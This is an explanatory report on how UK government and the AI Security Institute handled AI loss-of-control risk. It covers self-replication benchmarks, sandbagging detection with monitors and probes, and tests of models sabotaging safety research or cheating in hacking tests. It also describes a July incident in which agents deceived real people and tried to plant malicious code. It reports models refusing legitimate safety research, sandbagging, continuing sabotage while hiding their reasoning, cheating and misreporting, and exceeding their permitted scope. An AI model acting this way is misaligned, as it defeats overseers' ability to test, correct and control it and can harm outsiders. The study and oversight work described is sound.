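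Somani and colleagues treated loss of control as a problem of emergency planning. Someone has to notice that an AI system is escaping control, alert people who can act, and then contain the system. The study found gaps at each of these stages.

Detection depended mostly on the companies, which tested their models before release and monitored them afterwards, with little independent checking. Models may behave differently in tests and in use. Open models are even harder to monitor, because people can alter them without much oversight. There was also no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs would be best.

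Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks took no consistent approach to escalating incidents, and that there was no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. For example, if an AI agent that looks after a firm's servers started copying itself to rented computers abroad, an engineer who noticed could treat it as a bug to fix later, alert the head of security, or try to reach someone in government.

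They considered ordinary cyber-security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential for containment but possibly insufficient. Containment might fail altogether if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

Their recommendations fall mainly on governments and AI developers:

- Governments should agree a clear definition of loss of control with developers and others, along with criteria for detecting it. They should share more information, including about who is using large amounts of computing power.
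- Governments should consider making companies report AI risks and incidents, and should protect employees who disclose them.
- Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare containment measures that work quickly.
- Developers and outside researchers, together with bodies such as AISI, should give priority to alignment and to safety cases backed by validated evidence.

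AISI was already working on the last of these. It could not do most of the others, because it is a research institute that tests models by invitation and cannot oblige companies to report incidents or protect employees who reveal them. Those tasks would require action by ministers, and probably legislation. DSIT did have a unit to coordinate the government's response to AI risks, the Central AI Risk Function. The House of Lords Library describes the unit's work as including loss of control.

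The study's own definition shows why a shared one was needed. Somani and colleagues at RAND define loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Bengio and colleagues' definition doesn't require a catastrophe, but it does require that people have no clear way to regain control. If an AI system blacked out a city for a day before its owner shut it down, that would meet RAND's definition but not Bengio's. A copy of a model that nobody could find or delete, but that did little, would meet Bengio's and arguably not RAND's. A government reporting or counting such incidents would get different totals depending on which definition it had chosen.

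Other researchers have since tried to replace the single threshold with a scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades scenarios by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Gruetzemacher also complained that the literature still dealt almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, so in his view RAND's study had not yet had much effect on the field. AISI did work on the practical side, developing crisis exercises with RAND Europe and Mila for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir,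 van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these exercises, in which the officials played cabinet ministers facing a simulated AI emergency.

### New ministers and a director from GCHQ

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in a September reshuffle, about five weeks after the Alignment Project began. Kanishka Narayan succeeded Clark on 7 September, according to UK Parliament records. In October, Narayan told an MP that the institute "reports directly to me". He still covered AI in September 2026, when a Commons committee congratulated him on becoming Minister for AI attending Cabinet (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

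The institute's leadership also changed. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont had replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who had been promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for intercepting communications and for cyber security. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had also become the prime minister's AI adviser in August, so she was no longer working only for AISI.

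Transformer wrote that Beaumont's arrival appeared to cement the focus on national security and would probably strengthen ties with the intelligence agencies. That is a reasonable guess given his career. His statement to Transformer named no specific risks, so it does not show which he cared about most. He wanted the institute to anticipate "emerging threats" and said that nobody knew what AI would look like in 10, 20 or 30 years. He thought the right response was to "resist false certainty" and build up evidence so that the government could act "with proportion". This approach suits a disputed risk such as loss of control, but it would suit almost any other risk too.

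The government announced no change to the institute's remit after the appointments, and the institute gained no powers. In October a peer asked whether it would take on binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who answered for DSIT in the Lords, described its research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems. Kendall told a Commons committee on 3 December that she was considering legislation for "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one large bill, according to the House of Lords Library. Ministers had to talk about AI escaping human control more often that autumn, in good part because of MI5.

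### The MI5 speech of 16 October

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gives an annual public speech on threats to the country. McCallum (2025) spent most of that year's speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, on terrorism and on Russia, Iran and China. He said MI5 and the police had stopped 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020 and that the number of people MI5 was investigating for activity on behalf of foreign states had risen by 35 per cent in a year.

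McCallum raised AI near the end of his speech, as "one last risk I can't ignore". He began with misuse, saying that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and that hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber-attacks. He added that MI5 used AI too, for example to find the one photograph in a large collection that showed a gun. He then said MI5 also had to "scope out the next frontier", meaning dangers that might one day come from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

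He added caveats, saying he would choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scare-mongering". He was not forecasting Hollywood film plots, he said, and he described himself as on the whole a "tech optimist". But because AI's abilities were still growing fast, people would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about what defending the country might require in the years ahead. He said AI might never "mean" harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

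McCallum's speech contains no evidence about how likely such systems are. He gave figures for terrorism and state threats but none for this risk, cited no test or incident, and said no more than Kyle had about its size. MI5 is also not an authority on what AI models can do. The passage is better evidence of what the head of MI5 was willing to treat as its business. It supports the premise Kyle left unstated in February, that something can threaten national security without an enemy behind it. McCallum, whose job is to deal with people who do mean harm, said outright that intent was not necessary.

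McCallum also mentioned AISI alongside MI5 and GCHQ. In February, Kyle had named no partner for work on loss of control. McCallum did not announce a partnership either, and "thinking deeply" is a modest description of the work, but two intelligence agencies were now publicly associated with the subject.

Some of the coverage made stronger claims than McCallum's speech. The Independent reported that British spies "have begun work on tackling" the possible risk from "rogue" AI. McCallum did not use the word "rogue", and the claim that work has begun rests mainly on his closing remark, "We're on the case". Insurance Journal (2025) brought up the Terminator films but also printed his warning about hype.

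### From the speech to a standard sentence

Six days after McCallum's speech, a peer asked what the government made of his remarks. Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, replied on 5 November that, as the director general had noted, AI strengthened national security "but its misuse or loss of control poses serious risks". McCallum had not used the phrase "loss of control", and had spoken more cautiously, of potential future risks. Hanson added that the Home Office worked with technical partners, including AISI, to keep AI systems aligned with human values and their operators' intentions. In February the Home Office had been the institute's partner on crime. Hanson's answer used the institute's old name in one paragraph and its new name in another.

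Two days later, Baroness Lloyd answered a peer who had asked whether the government had assessed the effect of superintelligent AI on national security. In a sentence that became standard, she said that AISI focused on "emerging AI risks with serious security implications", and listed chemical and biological weapons, crimes such as fraud, and "the potential for loss of control presented by autonomous systems". She did not say whether the government had made such an assessment.

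That sentence begins by reworking a phrase Kyle used in February, "serious AI risks with security implications". His warning about the models was separate from the list that followed. In November officials kept the framing but moved loss of control into the list. The table shows how the list changed.

| Text | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Crime | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle, written statement, 24 February | "chemical and biological weapons" | "cyber-attacks" | "fraud and child sexual abuse" | Not in the list; later, risks "from the models themselves" |
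| Lloyd, 28 October | "chemical-biological risks" | "cyber" | "criminal misuse" | "risks from autonomous systems" |
| Lloyd, 7 November | "chemical and biological weapons" | Not listed | "crimes such as fraud" | "loss of control presented by autonomous systems" |
| Narayan, 3 December | "chemical and biological weapons" | Not listed | Not listed | "loss of control presented by autonomous systems" |
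| Lloyd, 17 December | "chemical and biological weapons" | Not listed | Not listed | "loss of control presented by autonomous systems" |

The October list has a different source, AISI's research agenda. Its four items match the agenda's first four domains, in the same order. Lloyd left out the last two domains, Societal Resilience and Human Influence. These include the research on people relying too much on AI, which is the work closest to the passive route to loss of control.

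By December, the only examples left were chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. Child sexual abuse was no longer listed by October, nor fraud after 7 November. Cyber-attacks, which Kyle had named in all his February texts, appear in none of the three later answers. These omissions do not show that the institute had stopped working on those risks, because all three lists begin with "including" and so give only examples, and the institute still had whole teams for cyber and criminal misuse.

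Much of the change probably came from the questions ministers were asked. Lloyd and Narayan gave all three answers in reply to questions about superintelligence, where loss of control is a more obvious concern than fraud. But ministers did not always mention control when asked about superintelligence. In October, an MP asked about compulsory testing of advanced AI and superintelligence before release. Narayan replied that AISI had tested over 30 models and that their abilities were clearly rising, but did not mention control. Five days after first using the standard sentence, Lloyd answered another question touching on superintelligence by saying that AISI had "deepened our understanding of national security risks". By the end of the year, ministers were using the standard sentence regularly, but not every time.

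It is harder to say whether McCallum's speech caused the new wording. AISI had used the phrase "loss of control" since March, so officials did not need to get it from MI5. The speech did prompt questions. Hanson was answering one of them, and Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum in the question he put down for debate in January 2026. On 9 December an MP asked about reducing the risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", repeating McCallum's phrase word for word without naming him.

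Narayan answered that last question on 17 December and gave the fullest account of the risk by any minister that autumn. He said models might behave in unintended ways, and that the possibility of this leading to loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". Tracking the abilities that could help AI evade human control was one of the institute's research priorities. He then said "that is why" the institute had launched the Alignment Project. This does not quite follow, because the project funds research on giving AI systems the right goals and does not measure what they can do. AISI published its measurements the next day in its Frontier AI Trends Report. Narayan also gave the project's budget as "up to £15m", whereas the July announcement had given it as over £15 million.

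These answers are less alarming than Kyle's Munich warning of catastrophe. Narayan and Lloyd acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence and said that people must take the possibility seriously. Ministers now routinely mentioned loss of control when describing the institute, but none of the November and December answers mentions a catastrophe, which was the reason Kyle gave for including it.

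None of them defined loss of control either. Narayan described models that behave in unintended ways, which would exclude cases where someone sets a system loose on purpose. McCallum's phrase, "evade human oversight", would exclude cases where a lender's staff stop checking a system that works as instructed. RAND had asked governments in July to agree on one definition. In February 2026 an MP asked Narayan how his department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition.

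## What the institute's tests of AI autonomy have found since the renaming

Kyle gave no test results when he told his Munich audience that AI could undermine human control. Within three months, AISI published results on self-replication across the internet. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not copies it cannot find, so a system that could replicate without help would be much harder to bring back under control. The institute's staff thought the consequences might range from a nuisance, such as a persistent spam bot, to costly cyber-attacks.

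### The self-replication benchmark

In AISI's *RepliBench*, the staff describe a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that they can run on one model after another. A modified form of fault tree analysis gave them four groups of abilities that a system would need:

- getting hold of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- obtaining the money or computing power to run copies
- installing copies on new computers
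- keeping those copies running for long periods without coming back under human control

The benchmark has 20 evaluations, each with one or more tasks. The May agenda gave the number of tasks as 50, while the RepliBench post gives 65 in its text and 86 in a diagram caption. AISI does not explain the difference. Its staff may have counted at different times, or counted easier and harder versions of a task separately.

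The institute tested seven leading models, which the post does not name. The best scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. The scores use "pass@10", which normally means the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. By that measure, even a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts would score slightly above 50 per cent. The measure suits a danger where one success might be enough, but a score above 50 per cent doesn't mean that the model usually succeeded.

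The models did well where they had a clear interface, such as the website of a company that rents out computing power. They failed completely at an identity check like those financial firms use, and they struggled to set up lasting copies or get past realistic protection for a model's weights. AISI concluded that no model could yet do everything replication requires. It expected scores on the identity check to improve because better image generators had come out since the tests.

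Some failures were unrelated to skill. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, skipped steps that looked ethically dubious, or noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. A low score may therefore reflect reluctance as well as inability.

### The loss-of-control chapter of December 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was the institute's first public analysis of trends across the more than 30 models it had tested. One chapter is titled "Loss of control risks", a heading the May agenda did not have.

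The chapter covers risks from models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways". The staff write that, in the worst case, this could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". They call this uncertain but say it deserves close attention because it would be so severe. Kyle had made the same argument in Munich.

Narayan's written answer of the previous day shares several phrases with the report, including the statement that many experts take the possibility seriously. Officials probably drafted the answer from the report and left out its mention of catastrophe.

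The chapter describes the risk as starting with a model misbehaving, so it doesn't cover passive loss of control or people who deliberately set a system loose.

The staff tracked two abilities that could help a system evade control, one of which was self-replication. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. These figures are average success rates over repeated attempts, a stricter measure than the one used in the spring, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier "15 of 20".

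AISI also published the top score in each group of abilities for the third quarter of 2025:

| Group of abilities | Best score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Installing copies on new computers | 46% |
| Keeping copies running | 70% |

The staff describe models as strong at the early stages and weak at the later ones. The scores support this for installing copies, but the 70 per cent score for keeping them running is not far below 80. The staff's main caveat is that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

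Models also improved on other tests of autonomy. In late 2023, the most advanced models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person more than an hour. By mid-2025, the most advanced models completed 42 per cent of such tasks on average.

### From a test score to a loss of control

A 60 per cent success rate on these tasks does not mean a 60 per cent chance of escape. Any conclusion about human control would also depend on several other things being true.

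The score has to reflect what the model can really do. It may be too low because the model held back or the testers did not give it the best tools. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate the upper limit of models' abilities, since it often cannot train them further and does not always give them as much computing power as they could use. The score may also be too high if the model found a shortcut that would not exist outside the test.

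The real task also has to be about as hard as the simplified one, but it is probably harder. For example, a simulated payment company has no fraud department that might ask questions.

A model would also have to combine these abilities. If one model had all four of the top scores in the table, each score was its chance of passing that stage, and the stages were independent, it would pass all four about 22% of the time (0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70), and that is on simplified tasks. This is only an illustration, because real stages are not independent, a model could try again after failing, and in the real world it would have to do all this without anyone noticing.

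Even a successful copy would not by itself meet Bengio and colleagues' definition. If the developer found and deleted the copy the next morning, the incident would be a serious security failure but not a loss of control.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. AISI claimed only that models that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate by themselves. This would support a safety case based on a model's inability to replicate. In spring 2025 every model tested failed the identity check, which was good evidence for that argument, although a human accomplice could have passed the check for the model. The argument weakens as scores rise. Tests of the whole process in a realistic setting would help, but in 2025 the staff still listed them as future work.

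AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could replicate, "nor that it would attempt to do this spontaneously". The second point concerns propensity rather than capability, since a model may be able to replicate without being inclined to try.

The chapter blurs the difference between capability and propensity when it defines self-replication as models copying themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", which is partly a matter of propensity. But RepliBench gives models tasks to carry out, so it measures what they can do when asked.

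AISI's emphasis changed during the year. In the spring, its staff cited other groups' experiments in which models had tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of human control, and suggested that the main barriers to this happening in the real world might be ability rather than motive. In December, they reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The two statements are compatible because the earlier experiments had put models under conditions that encouraged such behaviour. Still, the spring post makes the remaining barrier sound weaker than the December report does.

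### Models that underperform on purpose

The other ability in the December chapter was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging matters more because it makes test results unreliable than because it could help a model escape. If a model can hide its abilities, low scores on RepliBench no longer support an argument that it is safe.

AISI found that some models, including open models several generations behind the leading ones, could sandbag (deliberately underperform) when told to. Its researchers tried two ways of detecting this. In the first, a monitor read the model's answers and its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The second used a probe, a small program trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Probes worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate on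 a larger model with a more complicated task. The monitors in particular had trouble telling deliberate failure from honest mistakes, which models make more often on hard tasks.

The staff also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for cases of models sandbagging without being told to. They found no model whose written reasoning mentioned failing on purpose, though a few models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. This evidence is useful, but it depends on models writing down their intentions. In July 2026, AISI studied a different kind of misbehaviour and found that models often did not mention it in their reasoning.

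### Would models sabotage their overseers' research?

By late 2025 AISI was also testing propensity directly. In tests it described that November, Anthropic's Claude models played research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. AISI found no sabotage, but two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part. They cited concerns about the direction of the research or about involvement in their own training.

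AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, posted in April 2026, describes a larger version of the experiment. The staff wrote 297 scenarios, some of which threatened the tested model's continued operation. Four Claude models each worked through complete research tasks without human help. Another AI model and human reviewers checked the transcripts for sabotage.

None of the four models sabotaged anything unprompted, and the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. These results are encouraging but don't rule out rare sabotage. A model that sabotaged one task in 1,000 would complete 297 independent tasks without sabotaging any about three times in four.

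In a new test, staff gave each model work that another model had begun to sabotage, and watched whether it would fix the work or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent and Opus 4.6 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, in 65 per cent of cases its private reasoning did not match what it told the user, against 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the staff did not know why.

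AISI treats this evidence as less direct because models in ordinary use may seldom inherit half-finished sabotage. They could still do so in a company where several models work on the same project. It is not known whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

All these results share a weakness that the staff call evaluation awareness. When asked, every model could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use, and may have behaved better because of it. Making the tests more realistic is hard. In another experiment that April, the institute's engineers put an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and tried to conceal where it was. According to AISI, the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

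The institute also ran the sabotage tests on only one company's models, in collaboration with that company. Anyone who shares Khlaaf's doubts about testing in partnership with industry would want similar results for competitors' models.

### What makes models disobey

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) say that loss-of-control risks motivated their research in *Propensity Inference*. They switched features of a situation on and off at random, in many combinations, and used statistics to estimate how much each one affected a model's behaviour. Earlier experimenters had often looked for alarming behaviour and reported it, so nobody could tell whether the model had acted on a bad motive or misunderstood.

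If a model deletes a message recommending restrictions on it, but stops doing so when researchers clarify its instructions, the deletion was probably a misunderstanding. If it deletes such messages more often when its goals conflict with its operators' goals, the behaviour looks more like misalignment.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports more than 600,000 tests on 23 models in 11 simulated environments. The study varied 12 features. Six were "strategic", meaning that they ought to matter to a system pursuing its own ends, such as whether anyone was monitoring it. The other six, such as the date of the scenario, ought to matter less to such a system.

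Strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour on average, and between roughly 30 and 70 per cent for many individual models. Giving a model an explicit goal multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5, as did implying that people wanted something different. An increase of that size would raise a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent to about 3 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent to 60 per cent. Plain instructions also had large effects, including telling a model not to do things that people would disapprove of.

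AISI concluded that some of the one-off incidents in earlier research partly reflected genuine misalignment in those situations. It also acknowledged that the half-and-half split would have been different with other features, and that it did not know why a conflict of goals changes behaviour. A conflict might merely draw the model's attention to the chance to delete something. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a member of the team, describes the study as primarily a contribution to method.

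More capable models were not clearly more strategic, although some evidence suggested they responded more to conflicts of goals. This matters for policy because it gives only limited support to the common fear that the problem will grow with capability. The study cannot rule out that later models will behave differently.

### Misbehaviour without prompting in 2026

In most of the evidence on propensity before July 2026, models behaved well. That month, AISI reported on whether models cheated during tests of their hacking skills, meaning that they took actions outside the permitted scope of the task. Every model it had checked had tried to cheat, and models did not reliably admit it when asked.

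The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for five models, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The testers had not prompted any of them to cheat. When asked about it later, the models said less than half the time that their actions were wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI cautioned that cheating need not involve an intention to deceive, and again found no clear link between cheating and capability.

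Taking a forbidden shortcut to a test answer falls far short of resisting shutdown, but it does show a model going beyond its instructions unprompted, which the sabotage tests had not found. The two kinds of test also ranked the models differently. Mythos Preview continued sabotage most often and cheated least, while Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage but cheated in 9.1 per cent of runs. Good behaviour in one test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

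Later that month, some agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* (2026) that this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly "in the real-world". On 28 September, AISI announced that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks hide malicious code in software that other people rely on. An increase in one company's models does not yet establish a trend, but it contrasts with the April study, which had found no clear pattern.

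The most recent scores by group on RepliBench, the replication benchmark, date from the third quarter of 2025, when the leading models were considerably weaker. AISI's list of its posts to 26 October 2026 includes a new benchmark from March that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, but no post devoted to newer RepliBench results.

### Compared with the evidence on cyber misuse

AISI's case on cyber misuse is stronger than its case on loss of control, largely because there is less to prove. Many people already want to break into computers, so once researchers show that a model can help them, they don't need to assume anything about the model's goals. For loss of control, they would also have to show that a model would act against its overseers and that the overseers could not stop it.

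The cyber results are also easier to interpret because staff grade tasks by the experience a person would need, from a non-expert to a specialist with more than ten years in the field. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks. By the third quarter of 2025, the best averaged 50 per cent. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

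Mythos Preview also became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that an OpenAI model then became the second to complete one of the institute's attack simulations, so the capability is not limited to one developer's models. AISI has published no comparable end-to-end test of replication.

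In December 2025, AISI wrote that leading models still struggled with realistic attacks that require success at several stages. Four months later, one of them completed such an attack. Replication also requires joining stages together, and models' difficulty with this was one of the better reasons for thinking that they could not yet replicate. Such fast progress is a reason for caution about the reassuring parts of the replication results.

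The cyber evidence also has gaps, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. It planned to add monitoring and real-time responses to its simulations. These tests would measure the threat from criminals and also give some idea of whether defenders could stop an AI system acting on its own.

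## The remit in 2026: questions in Parliament, incidents and proposed laws

By the end of 2025, ministers regularly listed loss of control among the institute's subjects, but none had explained what the phrase covered. In 2026, members of both Houses began to press them on it.

### The Lords in January

On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government about superintelligent AI. According to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary proceedings, he quoted the MI5 chief's warning about systems that may evade human oversight and the institute's own Trends Report, which gave the worst case as a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The minister replied that the government took the institute's research "very seriously" and repeated its policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use.

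That policy fits loss of control badly. The medicines regulator can check an AI tool that a hospital uses to read scans. But if a model escaped from its developer's computers before any hospital, bank or other customer was using it, it is hard to say which regulator would be responsible. A Liberal Democrat peer made a related objection three days later: "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator".

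The minister also raised human control unprompted, when a peer asked how superintelligence might affect the economy and jobs. She said the institute was tracking abilities that would "test the limits of human control", which she called one of the most pertinent questions about superintelligence.

Baroness Harding worried that the institute was working out what AI does "rather than what it should do". She proposed a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s, before many of the techniques it considered were possible. The minister replied that the institute already studied AI's implications with other research bodies, and did not take up her proposal.

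On 29 January the Lords held a full debate on Hunt's call for an international moratorium on superintelligence, which one speaker said was the second on the matter within a month. Hunt, who thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, wanted Britain to seek an agreement that would allow development only if it was safe and controllable. According to Westminster Brief, a bishop and several others supported a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to staff at the institute, thought one would be unenforceable. Another peer feared that a one-sided pause would give the lead to North Korea or al-Qaeda, but thought there was probably no limit to what Britain should spend on checking that models were aligned and finding out whether a "kill switch" was possible.

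The peers disagreed about the moratorium, but none argued that the institute should ignore loss of control. In February 2025, critics had complained about what Kyle removed from the remit. A year later, the complaint in the Lords was that the institute could study this risk but could not make anyone act on its findings.

The minister neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She said AI had to remain "secure and controllable" and that the institute's priorities included tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control. She did not repeat the institute's worst case, which Hunt had read out. She ended with the economic argument that British resilience depended on being competitive in AI, and said that building and adopting it was the way to "keep us safest of all".

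### A risk without a definition

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The register is the government's published assessment of the emergencies Britain should prepare for. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February but did not say whether the next one would include them. He wrote that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a "chronic risk" and that a separate analysis of medium- and long-term challenges also covered AI. DSIT's own AI risk register, he said, did include loss-of-control scenarios.

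The difference between the two registers matters in practice because, as Jarvis explained, the scenarios in the national register inform emergency preparation. A chronic risk is a slow, continuing pressure, so it gives emergency planners no single event to rehearse. A scenario in which an AI agent spreads through company networks overnight would give them something to practise, which is close to what RAND had recommended in 2025. His answer also showed that someone in DSIT had written a description of what losing control might look like.

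DSIT was less forthcoming when an MP asked how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. In a short reply on 5 March, Narayan wrote that models might behave in unintended or unforeseen ways, and that many experts took seriously the possibility that this could lead to loss of control. He said the institute was researching both the abilities that could help AI evade control and models' propensity to take misaligned actions, and that the Alignment Project was distributing up to £27 million. He added that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps.

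Narayan named a possible cause of loss of control and described the research into that cause, but he did not define the term. He did not answer the second half of the question.

He could have quoted the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, for which his department's institute had helped provide the secretariat. Perhaps officials did not want the government to take a side while researchers disagree about whether loss of control has to be irreversible or catastrophic. An early official definition might have excluded cases that later turned out to matter.

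Researchers can tolerate the gap because they can define terms in each study, but it is more serious for the institute's remit. No Act of Parliament sets out what the institute is for, so only ministers' statements define its limits. Narayan's reply, like his December answer, mentions only models that misbehave, so an MP could not tell from it whether the institute was also supposed to study deliberate or passive loss of control.

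By March 2026 the Home Office, the Cabinet Office and DSIT had all used the phrase "loss of control" in answers to Parliament. In July 2025 RAND had asked governments to agree on a definition. Without one, the three departments might not have been describing the same risk, so MPs could not compare their answers.

### Narayan on the name and the "lived experience" of risk

On the day of Jarvis's answer, Narayan gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Chi Onwurah, a guest at the session, asked him why the government had renamed the institute. He warned that his account was second-hand because the decision was made before his time. According to the uncorrected transcript in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that AI "increasingly had national security implications" and that the institute was focusing more on "imminent national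 security". He added that the name had probably helped to attract certain kinds of talent.

Narayan described a change of emphasis, whereas Kyle had told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. "Imminent" is also an awkward word for loss of control, which the government's own advisers placed in the future.

Narayan, who had just returned from an AI summit in India, told the committee that the international conversation had moved away from "abstract, very long-term questions" and towards harms people were already suffering, such as violence against women and girls. He called this "a very helpful shift" and described the 2023 Bletchley summit, where governments had put loss of control on the diplomatic agenda, as "a very insular, elite conversation". Eight days later he signed the answer saying that many experts took loss of control seriously. A minister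 can welcome more attention to present harms and still fund research into future ones, but his remarks to the committee make it hard to argue that he regarded loss of control as his most pressing concern that spring.

### Irving's departure

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, announced in May that he was leaving. He had led its early work on safety cases and helped design its alignment research. He said that he was moving back to California for family reasons, that he planned to start a non-profit there for alignment research, and that he would continue to advise the institute.

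In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving placed the risks the institute works on along a spectrum from those "present today" to those that have "yet to appear". Misuse of AI for biological weapons was near the "present today" end. Loss of control was further along, because people still disagreed widely about its plausibility and details. He hoped governments would find "the wisdom to work on both kinds".

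The admission carries weight because Irving took the problem seriously. He thought progress on technical safety was too slow, and he was leaving one job on the problem for another. A chief scientist who wanted to protect his budget might have overstated the agreement. He also wrote of alignment research that "we don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work".

Irving once believed that most such research belonged inside AI companies, which have the best access to the most advanced models. After two years at the institute, he called this "a bad take" and argued that company safety teams tend to pursue a narrow set of strategies. His argument supports public funding of independent research on loss of control, though he conceded that some of the institute's work was good simply because it came from a strong independent group, and would have been as good outside government.

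### The July incident

Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took action against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI disclosed this in an incident report in August.

The test compared two simulated networks, and seven models made 122 attempts on them in total. In 10 of these attempts, agents went beyond what the task allowed, and staff counted 19 such actions.

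| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of nine runs in 43, about one in five, would be a poor forecast of how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety filters for hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access, conditions that members of the public do not get.

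In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived real people in the attempt. A volunteer maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". It did not expect human caution, which stopped this agent, to reliably stop a more capable one.

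The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, stopped related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. They told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left. AISI said it would arrange an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

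AISI blamed its own arrangements as well as the models. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It did not monitor the agents as they worked, and it had not told them not to deceive outsiders because staff had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty description of the task led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. The institute promised real-time monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and an audit of past tests. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October. On 23 October it published "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

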